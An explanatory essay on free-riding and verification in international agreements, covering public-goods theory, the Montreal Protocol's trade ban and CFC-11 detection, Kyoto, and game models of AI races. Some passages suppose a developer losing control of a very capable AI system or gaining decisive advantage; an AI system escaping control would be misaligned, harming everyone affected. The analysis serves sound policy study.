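# Free-riding and verification in international agreements on technologies with which one actor could harm everyone

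## What changes when one actor can harm everyone?

In international agreements on dangerous technologies, states promise to give up, limit or open to inspection something that could injure people far beyond the borders of the state that uses it. States have made such agreements on refrigerants, nuclear weapons, poison gas and germ warfare, and governments and researchers are now discussing similar ones for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). No higher authority can make states join or punish them for cheating, so an agreement works only as far as its members have reasons to keep it. Those reasons depend a good deal on how the technology causes harm.

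Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers put into refrigerators and aerosol sprays from the 1930s onwards. According to dpa-AFX's *2026 Ozone Hole Seventh Largest By Area* (2026), they circulate near the ground for decades without reacting. Higher up, in the stratosphere, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from that light. The damage fades slowly, and it comes from so many small releases that no single refrigerator makes a difference. In 1987 states agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase the chemicals out. The Antarctic ozone hole of 2026 was the largest in a decade because of that year's weather, and ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that researchers estimate recovery in the 2070s.

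An engineered pathogen is a virus or bacterium that someone has altered, for instance to spread more easily or kill more often. A single release by one laboratory, accidental or deliberate, would be enough to start the disease spreading from person to person. Every other laboratory and health ministry could face the consequences, however well it had behaved. Diseases can spread quickly even without engineering. The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), recalls that severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) went around the world within weeks while the Chinese authorities were keeping the outbreak secret.

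Single-actor risk is the chance that one actor's use of a technology causes a catastrophe for everyone, whatever the others do. The actor may be a state, a company or a laboratory.

### Public goods and promises between states

An intact ozone layer and a world without an engineered pandemic are both public goods, which benefit all states whether or not they helped to provide them. Economists define a public good as something that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop others from enjoying. Barrett's example is a meteor shower, which any number of people can watch at once and for which nobody can sell tickets.

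These features create a temptation to free-ride, which means benefiting from others' restraint or effort without contributing one's own. Within a country, the government overcomes this temptation by law, taxing people to pay for defence and fining factories that pollute. Between states, all contributions are voluntary. An agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no party gains by leaving it and no outsider gains by staying out, given how the others will respond.

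A state can let the others down by not joining an agreement, which is a failure of participation, or by joining and then breaking its rules, which is a failure of compliance. The United States declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, so it had no obligation under it to break. Barrett regards participation as the greater challenge for treaties, and the two goals conflict because negotiators can often win members by asking less of them. A state may also comply fully and still do harm if the rules are too narrow. The international health regulations in force during the SARS outbreak required states to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever, so China broke no rule by concealing the new disease.

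Monitoring is collecting information about what the parties to an agreement do, and verification is judging from that information whether they comply. For example, taking a satellite photograph of a new building is monitoring, and concluding that the building houses a forbidden weapons plant is verification. Two governments may study the same photograph and disagree. A wrong judgement matters more for some technologies than for others. A small hidden breach of the ozone rules adds only a little to the total damage, whereas one hidden pathogen programme may be enough to cause the harm the agreement is meant to prevent.

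### Sum, weakest link and best shot

Economists traditionally assumed that the available amount of a public good is simply the sum of what everybody puts in. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set two other rules beside that one. Write x₁, x₂, …, xₙ for the contributions of n states and X for the amount of the good that all of them enjoy:

- Summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = the smallest of the x's
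- Best shot: X = the largest of the x's

If three states contribute 5, 3 and 0 units, each receives 8 units under summation, 5 under best shot and 0 under weakest link.

Cuts in CFC emissions combine by summation, because a tonne less has the same effect wherever it comes from. The polio vaccines are a best-shot good, since an American foundation paid for the research and the whole world uses the result. The eradication of smallpox was a weakest-link good. No country could safely stop vaccinating while the virus survived in another. By Barrett's rough figures, about $100 million in outside assistance saved the world some $1.35 billion a year. The campaign nearly failed, partly because some poor countries lacked the means to do their share. Barrett's later book, *Why Cooperate?* (2007), keeps the three types but calls them aggregate effort, single best effort and weakest link.

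The temptation to free-ride differs between the rules. Under summation, each state's effort makes the next state's effort less urgent. With pollution the effect can be worse, because trade may move dirty industries to the countries that did not cut back. Under the weakest-link rule, a state that contributes less than the rest lowers the level for itself too, so it cannot free-ride. Hirshleifer found that the shortfall in supply is milder for weakest-link goods than under summation. It is worse for best-shot goods, where everyone can wait for somebody else to act. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this prediction in experiments where people chose their contributions in sequence, and the results strongly confirmed it.

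This is encouraging for agreements on single-actor risk only if every participant wants the good and can supply a share, because under the weakest-link rule any one of them can block it. Barrett classes defence against a bioterrorist attack as a weakest-link good, and expects states to spend too little on preventing an attack. Each state receives only a fraction of the worldwide benefit of its own precautions and cannot count on the others to take theirs, so it will tend to spend on limiting the damage at home instead, for instance by stockpiling vaccine.

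### Why restraint is a weakest-link good

Suppose twenty laboratories in twenty countries can each make a pathogen that would cause a global pandemic. Nineteen hold back and the twentieth releases it. All twenty countries now have a pandemic, and the restraint of the nineteen does not make it any milder. The actor who holds back least determines how safe everyone is, which is called the weakest-link rule. If the twenty were instead equally large producers of CFCs, nineteen of them stopping would cut the group's emissions by 95 per cent.

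When one actor can harm everyone, an agreement has to cover every actor capable of doing so, and their number grows as the technology becomes cheaper. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*, observes that the world can slow climate change without Monaco and Montenegro, because their emissions are too small to matter. An agreement on pathogens would have to include even a state of that size if it had a capable laboratory, but could leave out a very large state that had no means of making the pathogen and no prospect of acquiring them. Barrett doubts that an ordinary treaty suits weakest-link goods, because it binds only the states that choose to join. Under the constitution of the World Health Organization, by contrast, regulations adopted by its assembly bind every member that does not expressly reject them.

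Barrett's own classification is a little different. The book's summary table, reproduced by AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the long-term effects of AI, lists securing nuclear materials as a weakest-link good. It puts the non-use of nuclear weapons, non-proliferation and bans on biotechnology research in a separate category, mutual restraint, for goods that states supply by not doing something. Both labels can be true of one case, because "mutual restraint" describes the kind of act the agreement requires and "weakest link" describes how the acts combine. Mutual restraint requires no common fund, since there is nothing to build, but it is hard to enforce.

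### The arithmetic of independent risks

The example of the twenty laboratories assumed that one of them does release the pathogen. More often an actor who goes ahead with a dangerous technology only runs some chance of disaster. Let that chance be p for each actor, and let k actors go ahead. One actor avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − p. If the actors' fortunes are independent, all k avoid it with probability (1 − p)^k, so the total risk is

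1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each actor independently has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 2 per cent with one actor, 9.6 per cent with five and 33 per cent with twenty. A risk that looks tolerable to each of twenty actors therefore adds up to about a one-in-three chance of catastrophe for the world.

The formula also qualifies the weakest-link description. When p is small and the same for everyone, the risks nearly add up, so each actor who stops lowers the total by about the same amount. Persuading nineteen of the twenty to stop would reduce the risk from 33 per cent to 2, which is most of what a complete agreement could achieve. The weakest link dominates when actors differ. If nineteen careful actors each run a risk of 0.1 per cent and one careless actor runs a risk of 20 per cent, the total risk is 21.5 per cent. It would fall only to 20 per cent if all nineteen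 careful actors gave up the technology, but to about 2 per cent if the careless one became as careful as the others.

The formula assumes that actors fail independently, and the total risk may be lower or higher if they don't. Actors who copy the same design may share a flaw, and then their failures tend to coincide. If either all of them fail or none does, twenty actors are no more dangerous than one. Rivalry can raise the total risk if each new competitor makes the rest hurry and skip precautions, because p then rises with k and the total grows faster than it would with a fixed p. Risk accumulates over time as well. A single actor that runs a 2 per cent risk each year for twenty years also reaches a total of 33 per cent, if the years are independent.

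### Five technologies compared

Whether one actor can cause the harm matters to an agreement, but so do what a state gives up by joining, how much warning comes before the harm, whether anyone can repair it, and whether a state that cheats will be among the victims. The entries below are rough judgements, and some of them reduce a long dispute to a few words.

| Technology | Are there substitutes? | Does harm build gradually? | Can one actor cause it? | Is it reversible? | Does the cheat suffer too? |
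|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Yes, cheap and effective ones | Yes, over decades | No | Yes, over several decades | Yes, a little and late |
| Carbon dioxide | For many uses, and cheaper now than in the 2000s | Yes, over decades | No, though a few large emitters weigh heavily | Only very slowly | Yes, but some states far more than others |
| Nuclear weapons | In part: conventional forces or an ally's protection | No | In part | Arsenals yes, a nuclear war no | Not from building them; probably from using them |
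| Engineered pathogens | For much research, yes | No, a disease can spread worldwide in weeks | Yes | No, once the disease has spread widely | Probably, unless it has a vaccine ready |
| Advanced AI | Few for the most capable systems | Some harms do; a catastrophe might not | Disputed | Disputed | Yes if it loses control of the system; perhaps not if it keeps control |

Ozone-depleting chemicals and carbon dioxide both do harm gradually, as emissions add up, but the agreements on them have fared very differently. Anomaly attributes much of the difference to substitutes. Industry could replace CFCs cheaply, while low-carbon energy in 2009 cost far more than fossil fuel. Agreement can therefore be difficult even when harm is gradual and cumulative. Barrett wrote in *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe* (2016) that nobody had yet proposed a politically acceptable way to limit climate change,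 rather than just slow it.

Nuclear weapons fit the description of single-actor risk only in part. One government can start a nuclear war, and one detonation can destroy a city, but a worldwide catastrophe would probably take many detonations and a reply from another nuclear state. The harm therefore depends heavily on what other states do, which the definition of single-actor risk excludes. One more nuclear-armed state also doesn't undo all the restraint of the rest in the way that one surviving pocket of smallpox would have undone eradication. Nuclear agreements are still the longest experience states have of verifying restraint from a weapon of this power, and they are useful evidence if readers allow for the somewhat easier problem they address.

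The last column of the table can matter as much as the others. A state that secretly makes CFCs damages its own ozone along with everyone else's, but too slightly to deter it. A state that releases a contagious pathogen risks its own population, which should discourage a rational government from attacking deliberately. This risk does nothing to prevent an accident, and it may not deter a group that does not care whether it survives.

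With advanced AI, the answer depends on the danger, and experts disagree about how large any of these dangers is. If a developer lost control of a very capable system, it would suffer along with everyone else. A developer that kept control might gain a decisive advantage over others, who would bear the harm. AI Impacts, considering a future in which governments lead AI development, treats this second danger as a problem of mutual restraint, because each government would have to refrain from seizing the benefits for itself. It classes the technical work of making such systems safe as single best effort, like asteroid defence. Once someone had found and published a reliable method of control, every developer could use it, but it would not protect anyone from a developer that chose not to use it.

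## Why did the ozone agreement work?

In September 1987 negotiators from more than sixty countries met in Montreal and agreed that industrial countries would halve their use of CFCs by 1998 and, from 1992, freeze their use of halons, related chemicals used to put out fires. In London in 1990, the parties replaced the halving with a complete phase-out by 2000. Every state has since ratified the Montreal Protocol. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) reports that world emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95 per cent by the mid-2000s.

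### How industry came round

In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina suggested that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere and destroy ozone there. The United States then used nearly half of the world's CFCs. An executive of DuPont, the largest producer, told a Senate panel that the idea was pure speculation. Americans cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and then in 1978 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs as propellants except for essential uses. The ban caused little disruption because spray cans matter little to daily life.

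European governments declined to follow. Britain earned foreign exchange by exporting CFCs, and its government listened to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), another of the largest producers. As late as 1985 European officials were accusing the Americans of scaremongering.

DuPont switched in 1986 to supporting an international freeze. It had made progress with substitutes, and scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole the year before. Sunstein considers the company's motives unclear. CFCs were not especially profitable, public relations probably played a part, and American firms may have expected to beat foreign rivals in the market for replacements. A firm that expected this would want the ban to cover everyone, and DuPont did warn that production might otherwise move to states outside the agreement. ICI later saw the same commercial opportunity. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties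 and the imperative of enforcement*, points out that the makers of CFCs were also best placed to make the substitutes, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed.

### What the United States stood to gain

The Reagan administration was divided until economists compared costs and benefits. The EPA's estimates for the United States, in billions of 1985 dollars, were as follows.

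| | United States cuts alone | All parties cut |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 1,352 | 3,554 |

The EPA estimated the benefits by projecting skin cancers and cataracts up to 2165. Nobody can confidently forecast health that far ahead, and the agency may have wanted the treaty to look good. But even if it had overstated the benefits of acting alone sixtyfold, the true benefits would still have exceeded the costs.

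The United States wanted a treaty, even though cutting emissions alone was well worth the cost, because its own cuts would have protected the ozone layer only partially and for several decades, while a treaty could make the protection last. Without any controls, the layer was forecast to shrink by 15.7 per cent by 2050. American cuts alone would have limited the loss to 10.4 per cent, and the treaty would have limited it to 1.9 per cent. By 2100, the loss would have reached 50 per cent without controls and 49 per cent with American cuts alone, because growing emissions elsewhere would have cancelled nearly all the benefit of those cuts.

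Sunstein concludes that ozone was not a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. The United States stood to gain from restraint whatever the others did. Many states also cut their emissions earlier and further than the Protocol required. He concedes that this evidence is weaker than it looks, because some of them may have acted expecting a treaty. It is also little help in explaining the states that hesitated. In 1987, European governments wanted only a freeze, and developing countries saw no reason to make cuts at their own expense. Skin cancer caused by ozone loss mainly threatens light-skinned people, so many developing countries had less to gain. The treaty itself had to give all these states a reason to join.

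### Why such agreements usually stay small or shallow

Theory gives little reason to expect that the ozone agreement would work. *The Politics of Global Public Goods* (Harstad, 2024) sets out a short version of the standard model, in which identical countries can freely join or leave a treaty on a harm that adds up across countries. Each country chooses a cut x that costs it x²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. It gains an amount a from every unit that any country cuts. A country acting alone cuts until one more unit would cost as much as it gains, so x = a. The m members of a treaty also count one another's gains, so each cuts ma.

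Suppose that one member leaves. It returns to a cut of a. The other m − 1 members now have one country fewer to consider, and each relaxes its cut from ma to (m − 1)a. The departing country therefore

- saves costs of (m² − 1)a²/2
- loses benefits of 2(m − 1)a², half of them through its own smaller cut and half through the smaller cuts of the others.

A country stays only if it would lose at least as much by leaving as it would save, which simplifies to a group of at most three countries (m ≤ 3). With a = 1, a country that leaves a group of ten saves 49.5 and loses 18. The saving grows roughly with the square of the group's size, while the loss grows only linearly.

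The number three depends on these particular cost and benefit curves, and real treaties often have many more members, so Harstad treats the result as a starting point. In a companion chapter, *On International Cooperation* (2024), Harstad compares "deep-but-narrow" agreements with "broad-but-shallow" ones and finds that modest demands can bring in more countries. When the required cuts are small, a state saves little by staying out. But free-riding persists in a shallow treaty. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, describes such a treaty as one in which everyone takes part but does too little.

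One objection to this pessimism is that states deal with each other for decades and can threaten to stop cooperating with any state that cheats. In theory, such threats can sustain any agreement if governments care enough about the future. Barrett replies that the threats are often not credible, because loyal members who punish a defector by increasing their own pollution also harm themselves and would do better to forgive and renegotiate. A larger benefit from free-riding calls for a harsher punishment, which harms the punishers more and makes the threat harder to believe, so cooperation is often hardest where it would achieve most.

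### How the trade ban changed the choice

The Montreal negotiators found a threat that members would want to carry out. The Protocol bans members from trading with non-members in ozone-depleting chemicals and in products that contain them, such as refrigerators. Barrett built a simple model of this ban in 2016, and lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum, *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), give its payoffs. The numbers below are invented to show how the model works.

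In a simple model with ten equal states, giving up CFCs costs a state 9 units and brings 4 units to each of the ten, including itself. If all ten give them up, each is better off by 40 − 9 = 31 units. But a state's own decision to join always costs it 9 units and returns only 4. If trade in these goods with any one partner is worth 2 units, and the ban stops all such trade between members and outsiders, each state has the following payoffs, with lost trade subtracted.

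| Other states that have joined | No ban: join | No ban: stay out | Ban: join | Ban: stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0 | −23 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 12 | −5 | 6 |
| 5 | 15 | 20 | 7 | 10 |
| 6 | 19 | 24 | 13 | 12 |
| 9 | 31 | 36 | 31 | 18 |

Without the ban, staying out is better by 5 units in every row, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. With the ban, the best choice depends on the others. The first state to join would lose its trade with all nine outsiders, so nobody wants to go first. Once six states are in, an outsider loses more trade by staying out than by joining, and the rest follow. In general, if c is the cost of joining, b the benefit a state gets from its own cut, g the value of trade with one partner and N the number of states, joining pays when the number of others already inside is at least

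(N − 1)/2 + (c − b)/(2g).

The threshold here is 5.75 members, so joining becomes the better choice once there are six. The ban has turned the free-rider problem into a coordination problem, in which each state wants to join only if enough others do.

Coordination can still fail, because a world in which nobody joins is also stable. The Protocol addressed this by taking effect only after at least eleven states, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so no state had to bear the costs of membership while only a few others had joined. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) tested the value of such a rule in laboratory games that linked trade to a public good. Groups attempted the link more often when a single player could impose it on everyone, but they coordinated less reliably. Requiring a majority large enough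 to tip the rest led to fewer attempts, but a larger share succeeded and groups did better overall. Barrett and Dannenberg also cite a 2015 study by Wagner, which found that early ratifications of the Montreal Protocol caused other states to ratify.

The trade that a ban cuts off must also be valuable enough to make countries join. If trade with each partner were worth only half a unit in the example, a country would still gain by staying out even after all nine others had joined. Members must also be willing to enforce the ban, since it usually hurts both sides. Leakage, the movement of production to countries outside an agreement, made them willing. Every CFC factory that moved abroad would have undone part of the members' effort and taken business from their firms, so closing their markets served their own interests. Leakage normally makes free-riding worse, but Barrett observes that here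 it made the threat of a ban believable.

By 2008 the members had never had to impose the trade ban. The possibility of trade penalties also helped with Russia, which was already a member. When Russia warned that it would not comply, the other members hinted at restricting its trade, and according to Barrett the hint was enough.

### Paying poorer states and counting the chemicals

Developing countries used few CFCs in 1987, but their consumption was growing. India and China argued that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had produced more than 90 per cent of the CFCs and should bear the burden. The Protocol initially gave poorer states more time. They could increase their use up to a set level for ten years and then had ten more to halve it. In 1990 the parties added the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' costs of complying.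 China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By July 2007 donors had contributed $2.27 billion.

Enforcement remained a problem even with the fund. In Barrett's analysis, the agreement now had to get rich countries to pay for cuts elsewhere as well as cut their own emissions. The fund also made the trade ban easier to defend. A state that had done little to cause the damage, and expected little benefit from repairing it, could reasonably have called the ban coercion if nobody had offered to cover its costs.

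To check compliance, the treaty relies on governments to report each year how much of every controlled chemical their country produced, imported and exported. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 50 has consumed 70. Because the treaty limits both production and consumption, a country cannot comply simply by closing its factories and buying the chemicals abroad. Customs records provide a partial check on the figures, since one country's exports should appear among another's imports. But the reports will omit the output of any factory hidden from its own government.

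### Carbon dioxide and the Kyoto Protocol

The harm from carbon dioxide also depends on total emissions, and governments responded with a treaty that looked similar to the ozone agreement, with national targets and dates. The Kyoto Protocol required industrial countries to reduce their greenhouse gas emissions by about 5 per cent on average in the years 2008 to 2012. The United States stayed out. China, India and other developing countries joined, but the treaty set no limits for them. Russia's limit equalled its emissions in the base year, and because its economy had shrunk, its emissions were already 28.7 per cent below that level in 2005.

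Canada joined the Kyoto Protocol and promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but by 2005 they were about 30 per cent above that target. For every 100 tonnes a country emitted over its target, the Kyoto rules required it to cut an additional 130 tonnes in the next period. As Barrett explains, the country had to impose this penalty on itself. Its next limit also required its consent, so it could ask for one high enough to offset the penalty, or decline to take part. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011.

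Scholars disagree about which difference between the Montreal and Kyoto protocols mattered most. Sunstein emphasises national costs and benefits. Influential analyses at the time suggested that the United States would lose from Kyoto even if every party complied, and American industry, which had no cheap substitute to sell, opposed it. Barrett gives more weight to enforcement and thinks that protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight. The two accounts are compatible if they apply to different states. Self-interest explains why the United States pressed for strong ozone controls, and the trade ban and the fund explain why states with less to gain followed.

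Copying the trade ban would not have made Kyoto work. CFCs went into a short list of products that customs officers could identify. Manufacturing nearly all goods emits some carbon dioxide, and two identical products from the same country may have caused very different emissions. The Montreal parties considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, and dropped the idea as impractical. A ban on all trade with non-members would be simple to apply, but it would cost members so much that outsiders might not believe the threat.

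The 2015 Paris Agreement was shallow, letting each country choose its own contribution. Almost every state joined, though *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World* (2026) records that the United States left again in January 2026. The ozone treaty has unintentionally helped the climate a good deal, because CFCs are strong greenhouse gases. Barrett cites an estimate that by 2007 it had cut greenhouse gas emissions four times as much as Kyoto was meant to.

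### The CFC-11 episode

The ozone agreement has had one serious case of cheating. Manufacturers used CFC-11 to blow insulating foam, and governments had reported almost no production of it since 2006. Old foam and refrigerators still leaked the gas, but its concentration in the air should have fallen steadily. In 2018 a group led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the fall had slowed by about half after 2012. The group calculated from measurements at remote stations around the world that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, an increase of about a quarter. Leaks from old equipment did not seem to explain the increase, so the group suspected new, unreported production.

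Remote stations can detect a rise in global emissions but are poor at locating its source. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used readings from two stations closer to the likely source, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. Both take frequent readings and catch plumes of polluted air from the mainland. The researchers combined the readings with weather data in computer models that simulate how the plumes travel, a method they describe in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. They found that eastern China emitted 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with a standard deviation of 3,000 tonnes. Most of the increase came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

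This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the worldwide rise. The team could not say where the rest came from, because too few stations are near other possible sources. Air samples also could not identify the industry responsible, but in 2018 the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency and the *New York Times* reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The atmosphere is not following protocol*, officials arrived at one factory while the owner was admitting the violation to investigators, and ordered the plant to close. Chinese authorities also shut down some illegal production plants, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*.

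Emissions then fell quickly. By 2019 eastern China was releasing about 5,000 ± 1,000 tonnes a year, no more than before the increase began. Worldwide emissions fell by about 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019. The extra emissions had begun around 2013. Scientists reported them about five years later and located the main source a year after that. Some of the illegal gas has not yet reached the stratosphere. Foam in eastern China may hold up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than before 2013, and will release it slowly.

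Researchers nevertheless expect no substantial delay in the recovery of the ozone layer. According to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO)'s *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies remained in place. A single year is weak evidence of the trend, because winds and temperatures cause most of the variation between years. The 2024 hole was shallower than the 1990–2020 average, according to WMO's *Ozone and UV Bulletin* (2025), and the 2025 hole was also small. Levels of ozone-depleting chemicals change more steadily. In the Antarctic stratosphere, they have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared.

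The treaty survived even though the parties discovered the cheating late, because the damage built up slowly and the ozone layer could begin to recover once production stopped. Self-reported statistics, a few measuring stations and some help from journalists were therefore enough. The same arrangements would be years too slow against an engineered pathogen.

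## Is holding back in a state's own interest?

The trade ban in the ozone agreement gave states a reason to join by making it costly to stay out. When one actor's use of a technology could harm everyone, a state has some reason to hold back even without a treaty, because going ahead would endanger it too. It may hold back if it expects to lose more from the danger than it would gain from the technology. Whether it does depends on how large the danger is, what its rivals do and whether its own restraint reduces the danger at all. Most recent models of this choice concern AI, but much of their reasoning also applies to pathogens.

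### A game with two players

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system builds a better AI system, which in turn builds a better one. At a workshop in October 2026, some participants described the decision to start it as a prisoner's dilemma, and others disagreed. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), Conitzer set out a small game to see who was right.

Two players each decide whether to go ahead. Going ahead brings a player a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage of r, which both players suffer in full. Expected damage is the chance of a disaster multiplied by the loss it would cause. For example, a 5 per cent chance of a loss 30 times as large as the benefit gives r = 1.5. A player gets no benefit when the other goes ahead. Assuming that the damage adds up when both go ahead, one player's payoffs are as follows, and the other's mirror them.

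| Who goes ahead? | Any r | r = 1/4 | r = 3/4 | r = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 − 2r | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| This player only | 1 − r | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| The other only | −r | −0.25 | −0.75 | −1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At r = 1/4, each player does better by going ahead, whatever the other does, and if both go ahead, both are better off than if neither had. At r = 3/4, going ahead is still better by 0.25 whatever the other does, but if both go ahead, each gets −0.5 instead of the 0 they would get if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. At r = 3/2, the dilemma disappears because going ahead does a player more harm than good, so holding back is better by 0.5 whatever the other does.

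Conitzer next considers the opposite extreme, in which recursive self-improvement either always ends in disaster, whoever starts it, or never does, and nobody yet knows which. A second launch would then add no risk beyond that of the first.

| Who goes ahead? | Any r | r = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 − r | −0.5 |
| This player only | 1 − r | −0.5 |
| The other only | −r | −1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

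At r = 3/2, each player does best by making the same choice as the other. This is a stag hunt, and it has two stable outcomes. Either both players hold back or both go ahead, which is much worse.

Conitzer gives the example of two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be built of extremely flammable materials. If it is, one candle in either flat will burn down the building. Neither tenant would take that risk if they lived there alone. But a tenant whose neighbour lights candles every evening cannot save the house by going without, and may as well enjoy some too. It seems odd that both would light candles when they could both leave them unlit. Conitzer's best explanation is habit. The tenants used to burn tiny candles, which did no harm, and now that only large ones are on sale, each still expects the other to light them. AI developers may similarly have grown used to expecting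 one another to press ahead.

### Between the two extremes

The right model probably lies somewhere between these extremes, Conitzer thinks, but the article leaves that case open. It takes only one more number to fill the gap. Let two launches together cause an expected damage of (1 + a)r, where a lies between 0 and 1. The damage adds up fully when a = 1, and the second launch adds nothing when a = 0. A player then faces two comparisons:

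- If the other holds back, going ahead yields 1 − r and holding back yields 0. Going ahead is better when r is below 1.
- If the other goes ahead, doing the same yields 1 − (1 + a)r and holding back yields −r. Going ahead is better when r is below 1/a.

When r exceeds 1/(1 + a), both players are worse off if both launch than if neither does, so growing danger can make this a different kind of game.

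| Expected damage r | If a = 0.25 | Best choice for each player | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/(1 + a) | Below 0.8 | Go ahead whatever the other does | Both gain |
| From 1/(1 + a) to 1 | 0.8 to 1 | Go ahead whatever the other does | Prisoner's dilemma |
| From 1 to 1/a | 1 to 4 | Do as the other does | Stag hunt |
| Above 1/a | Above 4 | Hold back whatever the other does | Both hold back |

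With a = 0.25, the game is a prisoner's dilemma for a narrow range of r and a stag hunt for a wide one. Suppose r = 2. A player loses 1 if it goes ahead alone, 1.5 if both go ahead, and 2 if it holds back while the other goes ahead. It should then hold back unless it thinks the chance of the other going ahead is more than two-thirds. At r = 3 the threshold rises to 89 per cent, so a greater danger makes restraint easier to choose, even for a player that is quite suspicious of the other.

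The number a is smaller the more the two dangers overlap. If a = 0.25, three-quarters of the disasters that the second launch would cause would have happened anyway because of the first. Independent accidents overlap very little, so two laboratories that each run a separate 2 per cent risk of releasing a pathogen have a = 0.98. They are in a stag hunt only if r is between 1 and 1.02. Otherwise, they face either a prisoner's dilemma or a danger so great that each should stop whatever the other does. If rival AI developers' failures tend to coincide because their designs are alike, a is much smaller and a stag hunt is more likely.

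Negotiators need to know whether they face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state gains by defecting even if its rival holds back, so an agreement needs penalties such as the ozone treaty's trade ban. In a stag hunt, a state already wants to hold back if it is confident that its rival will too, so the agreement mainly has to provide that confidence.

This simple game leaves out what a player loses by coming second. Suppose a player who holds back while the other goes ahead also loses w, perhaps because the other can dominate it afterwards. The upper limit of the stag hunt then rises from 1/a to (1 + w)/a. With a = 0.25 and w = 1, a player would hold back regardless of what its rival did only if r exceeded 8, rather than 4. Fear of losing therefore makes states less willing to hold back alone, but the lower limit stays at 1, so it need not stop them from holding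 back together.

### When one side is ahead

The formal study of AI races began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report published in the journal *AI and Society* in 2016. In its model, each team has a level of skill and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety builds the first AI, which causes a disaster if the team's precautions fail. Suppose that two bitterly hostile teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, and that taking no precautions gives a team as much of an advantage as the largest possible difference in skill. The risk of disaster is then 50 per cent, and it rises to 80 per cent with five such teams. If there are two teams and each values the other's success at half its own, both take full precautions and the risk falls to zero.

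In this model no team can decline to build, and a disaster is no worse for a team than losing to a bitter enemy. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), allow the disaster to be far worse than defeat. Two states decide whether to race or pause in developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all economically relevant fields. Their choice depends on four quantities:

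- the capability gap, Δ, which measures how far the leader is ahead
- the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0, when losing is as good as winning, to 1, when the loser gets nothing
- the cost of catastrophe to each state, C, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1
- technological uncertainty, σ, which makes the lead a less reliable guide to who will win.

Racing makes a state more likely to win, but its system then has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses to put safety first runs no such risk and can still win. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the gap between them and σ is the uncertainty. This is 88 per cent for a gap of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.1. Racing against a paused rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), or about 4.5 at the same uncertainty.

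Roussel and colleagues distinguish four "worlds" by who finds it rational to race. Their formulas give the following limits when the winner takes everything and σ = 0.1.

| World | Who races? | Equal rivals | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Subversion | Only the laggard | Does not occur | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Trust | Both or neither | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
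| Safe Harmony | Neither | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

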